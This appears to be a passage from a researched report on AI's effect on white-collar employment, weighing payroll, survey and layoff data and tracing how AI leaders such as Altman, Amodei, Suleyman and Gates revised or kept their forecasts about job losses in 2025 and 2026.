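AI is not on course to have "fully automated" most office tasks by August 2027. Even if a good enough model arrived in early 2027, law and accounting firms would have only months to adopt it and stop checking its work. By that August, AI is more likely to be drafting most of what the imaginary lawyer writes, while she reads, corrects and signs it. That would be augmentation rather than full automation, though it could save her many hours a week.

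## What has happened to white-collar jobs so far?

Even AI that only helps with most tasks can let an employer manage with fewer people. The United States has about 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than it did in April 2023, but there has been no wave of layoffs. Employers have mostly hired fewer people, and the shortfall is clearest among workers under 26 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. AI probably explains part of the shortfall, but economists disagree about how much.

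### The missing jobs

The figure of 700,000 comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Two dozen companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers train for an economy with AI, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). The researchers took the growth trend in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 and extended it to the present. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but the country has only about 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The gap is 1.5 million jobs, or 4.5 percent. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023.

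About 700,000 of the missing jobs disappeared after April 2023. The other 800,000 were never created, but would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The researchers say of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place." A company can shrink without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace people who resign or retire.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend, which the researchers extended for about seven years. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly than that anyway, the gap disappears. An ageing workforce could explain some of that slowdown. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon makes a different comparison and finds twice as many missing jobs. That estimate covers five industries (finance, insurance, information, professional services and business services), so it includes a bank's security guards and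 leaves out a lawyer who works for a hospital. Levanon rightly argues that employment should be compared with what it would have been without generative AI, but extending an old trend doesn't show that, because the years since then also included the pandemic and higher interest rates.

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole fall. April 2023 was only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and few firms could have handed over much office work by then. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of huge pandemic-era hiring. But over-hiring explains the drop from the 2023 peak better than it explains why white-collar employment is now well below its old growth path, since a company that hired too many people in 2021 should return to that path.

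The report's evidence on entry-level workers points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The drop is modest, since a share that averaged 20 percent would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. Postings also count only the jobs employers advertise, which they may never fill.

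### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are better evidence because they count people who were paid. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025. Their August 2026 edition follows a fixed group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, through June 2026.

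They rank occupations by their exposure to AI and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

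Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period, which grew faster than American employers in general. Its growth can therefore be consistent with the finding that white-collar employment has fallen. The data are more useful for comparing younger and older workers than for counting how many jobs the country has lost.

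The records also show that the gap opened through reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Since 2022, firms have hired fewer people and fewer people have left, in exposed and unexposed occupations alike. A wave of layoffs would have increased departures, but young workers in highly exposed occupations became less likely to leave, and the drop was at least as large as in occupations with little exposure. Young workers who already had exposed jobs were no more likely to lose them than before, though those looking for such jobs would have found it harder to get one.

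The type of AI use matters too. Anthropic publishes an index that classifies people's requests to its model Claude as either handing over a task (roughly, automation) or asking for help with it (roughly, augmentation). Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both measures. In occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation measure, employment growth was about 10 percent lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and almost no different for those over 50. In occupations with more use of AI for help, employment growth was slightly higher for workers over 40.

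Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at replacing knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced staff also have knowledge from practice, which AI may make more valuable. This would explain why AI could hurt trainees while helping their managers.

The study does not show what has happened in the four occupations Suleyman named in February. The exposure measure ranks lawyers fairly low among people who could work from home, but ranks bookkeeping and auditing clerks fairly high. It would be wrong to conclude that law firms employ 19 percent fewer young lawyers because of AI.

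### Other causes of the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. But they test other explanations, using a version of the sample that goes back to 2018. In that version, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth.

Rising interest rates are an obvious possible cause of the gap, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When the economists adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, the gap stays at 18 points. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect on a software company that had relied on cheap funding to pay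 its programmers.

Over-hiring by technology companies doesn't explain much of the gap either, because removing those firms, or all computer occupations, from the data hardly changes it. This also counts against another possible cause, a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development.

The history before ChatGPT is harder to dismiss. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed during the first months of the pandemic, and have lost about 30 points since mid-2020. That fall erased the pandemic gain and left them about 17 points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that a return to normal should have stopped in late 2022. But the fall was about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT came out, so its speed shows no sign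 of AI's arrival.

Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because it is harder to train people remotely. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. The same adjustment reduces the gap in the payroll data only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the results most likely differ because the studies used different data.

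Adjusting for education does the most to weaken the case that AI caused the gap. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together leaves 8 points, with a margin of error from a 19-point loss to a 3-point gain. If the pandemic left students less well prepared, adjusting for education correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the knowledge that people acquire at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

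The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey result is statistically compatible with no gap. The economists' summary of the new edition, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces most of the difference to education, health care and public administration. It also reports that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

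Workers' caution about quitting may be another cause. Americans are "skipping" 349,000 resignations a month, or about 4.2 million a year, according to research from the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor reported in *Economic expansions don’t die of old age; they’re murdered* (Gioino, 2026). Each resignation would probably have left a vacancy. Beginners suffer most because they have no job to stay in. Exposed occupations could suffer more than others, since many require a degree and so hire more of their new workers at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that need no degree, which suggests that low turnover is not the whole explanation.

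AI has probably led employers to hire fewer beginners in some office jobs. None of the other causes explains why the losses are concentrated among young people in occupations where AI is used mostly to automate tasks. But the 19 percent figure is more likely to overstate AI's effect than to understate it.

### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University measured how the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. CFO Brew's *AI’s changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025) reports that they compared this with the speed of change when computers and the internet arrived. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises the study, which found that the labour market was broadly stable.

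If a town of 100 workers has ten bookkeepers and ten nurses, and later has eight bookkeepers and 12 nurses, its occupational mix has changed by two percentage points. The measure would pick up mass automation of bookkeeping. But if an accounting firm replaced its trainees with experienced accountants, the mix would not change, so the Yale result is compatible with a bad job market for beginners. The 33-month period also ended in August 2025, around when, by Suleyman's account, AI began to take over most code production.

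Unemployment figures are more recent and also show little effect from AI. In a July 2026 essay, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no material rise in unemployment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but academic economists have reached a similar result for recent college graduates, who ought to be the most vulnerable group. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government survey to study June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year when workplaces used enough AI for the effect to show.

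Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted people who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job, graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely, which gives a little support to the critics who blame working from home.

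A gloomier working paper from the US Census Bureau, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI are at first 5 percentage points less likely to have a job, and earn 13 percent less. Part of the drop in earnings comes from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

These two studies can both be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so losses in a few subjects could disappear in the average. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed, although she may earn much less than she expected. Cases like hers would also explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues see almost no effect on pay, because they look at the base salaries of people in exposed occupations and she doesn't work in one.

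Nearly all of this evidence is American. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, found in 2025 that one worker in four worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. It concluded that AI was more likely to transform these jobs than to replace them, according to Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*. That supports Suleyman's distinction between tasks and jobs, but it is a judgement about what AI could do to each occupation, not a measure of whether employers have cut staff. In countries where it is hard to dismiss people, even more of the adjustment would probably fall on new hires.

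### Layoffs and the reasons employers give

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers attributed about 55,000 of the cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. That is less than 4 percent of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, but the count covers only announced cuts. It would be low even if AI had greatly reduced hiring, because a company that decides not to recruit trainees has not announced a cut.

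It could also be too high, since it relies on what employers choose to say. Microsoft laid off about 15,000 people in 2025, when its engineers were using AI to write code and the company was spending heavily on data centres. AI may have done so much of the work that Microsoft needed fewer people. The company may instead have cut its wage bill to help pay for data centres, in which case AI caused the layoffs without doing anyone's job. Or it may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Outsiders can't separate these explanations, and executives may not be able to either, because all three affect the same budget.

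Microsoft also has reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in its job cuts, since crediting AI would advertise its products but might frighten its staff and customers. Its explanation matters for the national figures, because its 15,000 cuts equal more than a quarter of Challenger's 2025 total for job cuts attributed to AI.

Surveys of workers have problems too. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of a workforce of roughly 160 million would be nearly 5 million people, far more than employers have announced. But that figure is based on fewer than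 40 respondents, so it would change a lot if a few of them misunderstood the question or guessed wrongly about their employer's motives. Respondents also could not report jobs that companies had decided not to create.

Claims for unemployment benefits depend less on what companies announce. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to track AI-related job losses in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among the state's college-educated workers in exposed occupations. This is the main exception to the pattern of employers hiring less rather than laying off more. California's many technology companies may be early adopters of AI, but they also did much of the over-hiring, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused layoffs there.

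### How the results fit together

Suppose an accounting firm has 200 employees, 16 of them aged 22 to 25. In a normal year, six of those young employees leave and the firm hires six more. This year it uses AI to check invoices and hires only three. The table shows how the change would appear in each measure.

| Evidence | Result | What it would register at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, in Irwin and Brown | White-collar jobs 4.5 percent below trend | 1.5 percent fewer staff |
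| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in exposed occupations 19 percent below their peers' path | 19 percent fewer young staff |
| Yale Budget Lab, in Brookings | Occupational mix broadly stable | Almost nothing |
| Fairlie and Wu | No significant rise in graduate unemployment | Nothing, if the three graduates find other work |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | Lower employment and pay in exposed subjects | Lower pay, if the other work is worse |
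| Challenger, Gray and Christmas | About 55,000 cuts attributed to AI in 2025 | Nothing |

The firm has dismissed nobody, and its senior accountants may be busier and better paid than before, but it has closed half of its entry-level places. All six results could therefore be true of the same labour market. They still would not show that AI was the cause, because every row would be the same if the firm had hired three trainees because its clients were short of money.

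A stronger economy should make that easier to judge. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence in September that the American labour market's recovery had regained some momentum. If other employers hire freely in 2027 while offices still take on few beginners, high interest rates and nervous workers will become less convincing explanations for the lack of entry-level office hiring.

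The employment data do not yet confirm or refute Suleyman's February forecast, which was about tasks rather than jobs. The payroll records end in June 2026 and the graduate survey ends in August, both before Anthropic released the model that completed 41 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Firms also need time to change their hiring plans after they adopt a new tool. Even if AI were automating most office tasks by August 2027, much of the effect on jobs might not appear in the data until 2028 or later.

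## Which other AI leaders softened their warnings about jobs?

In May 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also gave the small number of visible job losses as his reason for changing his mind. Mousicos wrote in June that Suleyman had joined Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in reversing their predictions. But of the three, only Altman said he had been wrong about jobs. Amodei sounded more hopeful in early May, but he never withdrew his forecast, and he warned of lasting job losses two days after Suleyman's interview. Other AI leaders had played down the threat all along or kept warning about it, so there was no general softening of warnings among AI leaders.

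### Altman admits a mistake

In 2025 Altman had said that whole classes of jobs would disappear. But when Amodei made a much more pessimistic forecast that May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented Altman as the optimist. It quoted an essay in which he wrote that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity "unimaginable".

Altman revised his view on 26 May 2026, in an interview for a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He said OpenAI's technological predictions when it launched ChatGPT had been "roughly right", but that it had been "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects. He no longer expected the kind of jobs apocalypse that some companies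 in the industry "advocate or talk about".

Altman admitted that entry-level losses had come more slowly than he expected, and he predicted that the eventual losses would be smaller. He sounded surer of the first point than the second. He defended warning people about a "real risk" and added, "it still may." He cited no employment figures, so it is hard to tell how far the losses were below his expectations.

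His explanation came from an experiment in which he had AI answer his Slack messages and emails, with a note that the reply came from "Sam's AI". He then went back to answering some of them himself. He concluded that people care about dealing with other people, and that AI could not replace this human part of work.

This explains a chief executive's job security better than a junior analyst's. People who write to Altman want his attention because of who he is and what he can decide. But hardly anyone cares whether a person or a machine matched an invoice to a payment, and a lot of entry-level office work is like that.

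A simpler explanation is that AI could not yet do most of the work. As late as October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Models have improved a great deal since then, so if that was the obstacle, Altman may have been wrong only about the date. Some of the losses he expected may also have arrived without his noticing. Payroll records show employment of young workers lagging in occupations exposed to AI because firms hired fewer of them, which attracts less attention than layoffs.

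Altman also changed his mind about AI chief executives. In October 2025 he had said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company to have one. On 28 July 2026, he told the podcast Invest Like the Best that people don't really want one, according to *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. He said people want to know who makes a company's decisions and who will answer for them if something goes wrong.

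That is an objection to the "organisational AGI" in Suleyman's February forecast, because people might not let an AI run an institution even if it could. But the objection applies only to jobs that involve taking responsibility. A partner who signs off a set of accounts may keep their job while the staff who prepare the accounts lose theirs.

### Amodei's forecast and his appeal to Jevons

On 28 May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (May 2026 to May 2030). He said AI companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

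The claim about unemployment is much bigger than the one about entry-level jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US count about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States. If a fifth of them are entry-level, half of those would be about 3.2 million jobs, or 2 percent of a workforce of roughly 160 million. Losing them all at once would raise unemployment from its June 2026 level of 4.2 percent to only about 6 percent. A broader definition of white-collar work could bring the rate closer to 10 percent. Unemployment would reach 20 percent only if AI also displaced many experienced workers or set off a deep recession.

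Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He began by saying that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but he was more definite about jobs. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes his prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be "disrupted" in one to five years. Amodei also wrote that he "would bet pretty strongly" against the labour market adjusting to AI as it had to earlier technologies.

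He gave four reasons. AI is advancing unusually fast, and it can do many kinds of mental work, which leaves displaced workers fewer jobs to move into. It is also moving up from less skilled to more skilled work, and developers can quickly correct its weaknesses.

He then considered comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. He argued that if AIs were thousands of times more productive than people, even a tiny cost of dealing with a person could cancel the gain. People might still have something to offer, but their wages could be very low.

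Amodei's January forecast was slightly softer than his original one in May. "Disrupted" is weaker than "wiped out", since a job can change completely and still exist. He also kept the range of one to five years, so if he was counting from January, the end of the range had moved from May 2030 to January 2031. These changes attracted much less attention than the May forecast, perhaps because the January essay was so gloomy overall.

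On 5 May 2026, Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event in New York. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Amodei was now "changing the narrative". Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", making them about ten times as productive. He was appealing to the Jevons paradox, in which a cheaper service attracts so many customers that total work grows. In his example, customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep the same number of people in work.

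Amodei immediately qualified the idea. He said AI was moving faster than any previous technology, and that straining the economy this much could lead to "big disruption". Companies could use AI to do more with the same resources, which he said required creativity, or to do the same work with fewer resources, which led to layoffs.

At the event, he described how his forecast might fail, then gave a reason it might still come true. He did not withdraw the forecast or give a new number or date. He had already made part of the hopeful case in January, when he wrote that AI companies could steer their customers towards better ways of using AI, so the change in May was one of emphasis.

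Amodei's softer position did not last long. On 10 June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts. He thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. In a footnote, he added that the pace of AI might overwhelm mechanisms such as the Jevons paradox, which he had offered as a reason for hope five weeks earlier.

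Amodei's June essay gives no percentage or deadline for job losses. On Decoder two days earlier, Suleyman had also left out the parts of his forecast that could be checked. But Amodei became gloomier about how long the damage might last. He was now worried about a permanent fall in the demand for workers, whereas unemployment of 10 percent can end within a few years, as it does after most recessions.

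Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in the same month, with different measures for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and higher. For the first level, it proposed wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff, and for the second, longer unemployment benefits. The company wrote that it could not know which level unemployment would reach. Amodei's 2025 range had started at 10 percent, which the framework now treated as one case for governments to prepare for.

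In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes Amodei as moderating his position in May and escalating again in June. Lichtenberg also contrasts him with Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who wrote in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Both could be right, because McCrory's forecast ends in July 2027, when Amodei's original one would still have almost three years left. But McCrory's view makes the early part of Amodei's range look unlikely.

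### Leaders who had stressed tasks all along

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use. At an event for startup founders in summer 2026, he said that people had the story about AI destroying jobs completely backwards, 新智元 reports. He argued that they confuse the tasks in a job with its purpose. AI increasingly writes code and reads medical scans, but he said software engineering jobs had grown by about 10 percent in a year and radiology jobs by about 20 percent over several years.

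This is the distinction Suleyman drew in June, with better examples. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* independently supports the software example, reporting that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed rose more than 18 percent in a year, while openings overall fell 4.3 percent. But Huang chose two fields with large backlogs of work. Hospitals have patients waiting for scans, and companies have software they would like to build. A firm that prepares tax returns may have no such backlog, and as 新智元 points out, employers can also keep the savings and cut staff. Huang accepted that some occupations would disappear.

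James Manyika of Google has argued since his time at McKinsey that AI will eliminate some jobs, expand others and change many more. When Platformer asked him about Suleyman and Amodei in May 2026, he said people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would be gone in two years. He offered to "take the bet" against anyone who predicted it again.

Neither Amodei nor Suleyman had predicted that. Amodei had made his forecast only a year earlier, and it covered entry-level office jobs, with a deadline as late as 2030. Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, so Manyika could win his bet even if both forecasts came true.

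Manyika said labour economists mostly disagree about whether AI could almost completely automate 2 to 3 percent or 9 to 10 percent of occupations in the next decade. For that period, he was less worried about job losses than about helping people change jobs. His Google colleague Demis Hassabis, Suleyman's co-founder at DeepMind, told Wired the same month that replacing software developers with AI showed "a lack of imagination". None of these three men was retreating from an earlier warning.

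### Leaders who kept warning

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at a Vatican conference on the ethics of AI in the same week as Altman's interview. He said there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale", according to Axios. Like Amodei in his June essay, Olah warned of a great danger without saying how many jobs would be lost or when. His claim would be hard to disprove because he described only a possibility.

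Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, went further in a memo on 26 August. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) reports his prediction that there will be "far fewer" jobs than today unless governments intervene. Gates argues that earlier technological revolutions are a poor guide because they took generations and created new work that needed human thinking, which AI can also replace. He wants governments to consider reserving some jobs for people and taxing robots and AI use.

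Fried describes Gates as long one of technology's leading optimists, so his tone was darkening as Altman's grew lighter. But Gates had worried about automation before, and had been suggesting a tax on robots for almost a decade. He also told Fried that AI companies were more worried than their public statements sometimes suggested, and said, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." If he is right, a chief executive's softer public statement is weak evidence that the executive has become less worried.

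### Two accounts of the same month

On 27 May, the day after Altman's interview, Axios reported that AI's most powerful chief executives were "splitting into warring camps". It placed OpenAI on the optimistic side and Anthropic on the pessimistic one, mainly because of what Altman and Olah had said that week. Two weeks later, Mousicos wrote that Altman and Amodei had both backtracked in May.

Axios did not mention that Amodei had talked hopefully about the Jevons paradox three weeks earlier. Mousicos's article did not mention that Amodei had warned of lasting job losses the day before. It also said Amodei had predicted that AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, when he had said half of the entry-level ones, which made his change of position look larger than it was. The press had exaggerated Suleyman's supposed reversal in the same way.

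On 11 June, IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) reported Amodei's new warning that AI may cause large-scale, long-term job losses. But the same article also named him among the leaders who had shifted from warning about unemployment to talking about productivity and opportunity.

The table compares the people who had made notable statements both before and during this period.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position | What changed |
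|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2025: whole classes of jobs would go | 26 May 2026: fewer entry-level losses than he had expected, and no "jobs apocalypse" | The forecast, which became slower and smaller |
| Amodei | 28 May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, in one to five years | 5 May 2026: the remaining human work might expand | Only the emphasis |
| Amodei | 5 May 2026: as above | 10 June 2026: a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss | The emphasis, back towards warning, with no number or date |
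| Suleyman | February 2026: most office tasks fully automated in 12 to 18 months | 8 June 2026: "more and more" tasks automated, though roles need not go | The extent and the date, which he left out |
| Gates | For years, mostly optimistic, though in favour of taxing robots | 26 August 2026: "far fewer" jobs without intervention | The tone, which became darker |

Altman and Suleyman changed their positions in almost opposite ways. Altman said his predictions about the technology had been roughly right but his expectations about jobs had been wrong. Suleyman said he had never made a prediction about jobs, and his prediction about the technology became vaguer. They sounded alike in June because both were telling office workers not to panic.

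### Where Altman and Amodei stood in December

Altman has remained the more reassuring of the two. In August he criticised the AI industry for talking so much about extinction and job losses and failing to explain AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). He preferred to talk about personal freedom and the chance to start a small business.

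But Altman still expects a great deal of automation. In an October interview with Stanford's business school, he said AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, faster and more cheaply than people. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) also reports him as saying that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect. Suleyman's February forecast covered only tasks, whereas this one is about jobs, but Altman set no deadline. The qualification about how people do these jobs today matters a lot, because an accountant whose present job disappears may get a different one with the same title, or may have to start a small business.

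Amodei's company, Anthropic, has become more precise about the possible outcomes but not about which one to expect. In September, its economists published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts annual output by January 2030 at $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario, about 32 percent more than the $33.6 trillion expected without AI. In the middle scenario, output is about 8 percent higher than without AI.

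鲍 (2026), in *Anthropic又发文：AI时代的经济会是什么样子？*, explains that in the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but employers don't adopt it everywhere, and knowledge workers' pay stagnates while other workers gain. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost all knowledge work by itself and creates hardly any new knowledge work for people. Unemployment then rises above the level of a typical recession. Euronews took the headline *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) from this scenario, the only one of the three that resembles Amodei's 2025 forecast.

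Amodei does not seem to have abandoned that forecast. Puri (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, that Amodei had warned AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level office workers within five years. If those five years start in November 2026, they end 18 months after his original deadline.

In his latest remarks, reported on 7 December in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), Amodei said the risk to employment may limit how fast companies deploy AI in the United States. He opposed a pause by American companies alone. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This matches Anthropic's June framework, which backed government rules to slow the displacement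 of workers once unemployment reached about 10 percent, but only if the rules applied to every company. Anthropic argued that a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to those that did not.

Altman and Amodei agree that AI will take over much of what office workers do now, but they disagree about whether new work will appear quickly enough for the people AI displaces. Altman thinks the slow pace of change and people's preference for dealing with other people will prevent a catastrophe. Amodei thinks AI may learn the new work too, before displaced workers can move into it.

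## Why did the tone change?

Much of the apparent change in Suleyman's tone came from the press, which had reported his forecast about tasks as one about jobs. But he also stopped repeating his deadline, most likely because of public hostility to AI. Altman may simply have learned from events, as he says. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, which gave their leaders a motive to sound reassuring, but that doesn't explain Amodei's behaviour well and hardly applies to Microsoft.

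### Learning from events

Altman explains the change by saying he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by May 2026. The employment data partly support him, since there had been no wave of layoffs. Calling himself "pretty wrong" also gives people a reason to discount his next forecast.

He had less to take back than the headlines suggested. In June 2025 he predicted that "a lot of jobs will go away", but he also said that people had always been good at finding new things to do (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). He could accept that the losses were coming slowly without changing that view.

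The data alone don't explain why he changed his mind in May. Researchers at Yale had found a stable labour market the year before, but some newer figures suggested it was becoming less stable. Rogelberg reports that technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025, which is more than twice the previous year's pace. Meta, Amazon and Snap had cited AI as a reason for cuts.

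This explanation doesn't work for the other two men either. Suleyman told Patel that his beliefs had not changed, and his deadline was still at least eight months away. Amodei could see the same data as Altman, but in June he went back to warning about job losses.

If Altman softened his warnings because of the evidence, he should start warning again if far more beginners fail to find office work in 2027, even if that is awkward for OpenAI. A leader who softened his language for commercial or political reasons would have no reason to change it back in response to such evidence.

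### Public hostility

In May 2026, graduates at the University of Central Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, when she told them AI was "the next industrial revolution". UC Today's *Microsoft's President Has a Message for Graduates Anxious About AI* (2026) describes this as one of the first of several such incidents. At another ceremony, the audience heckled Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

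On Decoder, Patel raised the boos and local bans on data centres with Suleyman. He said that, in every poll, young people who use AI more also dislike it more. He gave no figures, and the pattern would not show that using AI causes the dislike. Students and junior office workers may use AI the most and also have the most reason to fear for their jobs. Patel also quoted Nadella, who had told Axios, "We need social permission for this."

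Politicians had begun to use the industry's warnings against it, so a chief executive who predicted mass job losses was helping to make the case for taxing his company. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres, citing Silicon Valley's own talk of a "permanent underclass" of displaced workers. Unions in California said they had collected more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-off 5 percent tax on billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom said that the pitchforks were already here, though he opposed the tax.

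Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded to the graduates on 10 June, two days after Suleyman's interview. In an essay, he called their reaction a "powerful wake-up call for the tech sector". The Next Web complained in *Microsoft’s president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) that he offered no policy changes. Smith also wrote that the graduates had answered "not so fast" to people in the industry who seem to want computers to take over jobs and AI to become "more capable than people", according to TechSpot's *Microsoft president says AI backlash at graduation events should be wake-up call* (2026).

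Smith's description comes close to Suleyman's job, which is to build AI that far exceeds people at many tasks. Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026) reports that a few days later Smith complained that the debate had been "too focused on grandiose predictions". He may not have meant Suleyman, but a forecast like the one in February had clearly become unwelcome at the top of Microsoft.

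Patel accused the whole industry of going "all in" on replacing jobs, asking for enormous resources based on its promises, and softening its stance only after political pushback. Suleyman replied that his beliefs had not changed, but this does not rebut the accusation, because people can choose gentler words without changing their beliefs.

His other remarks to Patel suggest that he did consider the effect of his words. He said "singularity" and "job apocalypse" were unhelpful ways to frame the future because they made AI seem like an inevitable threat. He accepted that people were anxious and frustrated, and welcomed protest. He said the right path involved "people changing course based on a response and reaction to that".

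Suleyman had a stronger reply to Patel's suggestion that executives now talked about healthcare to win back the public, pointing out that he had worked on healthcare for more than a decade.

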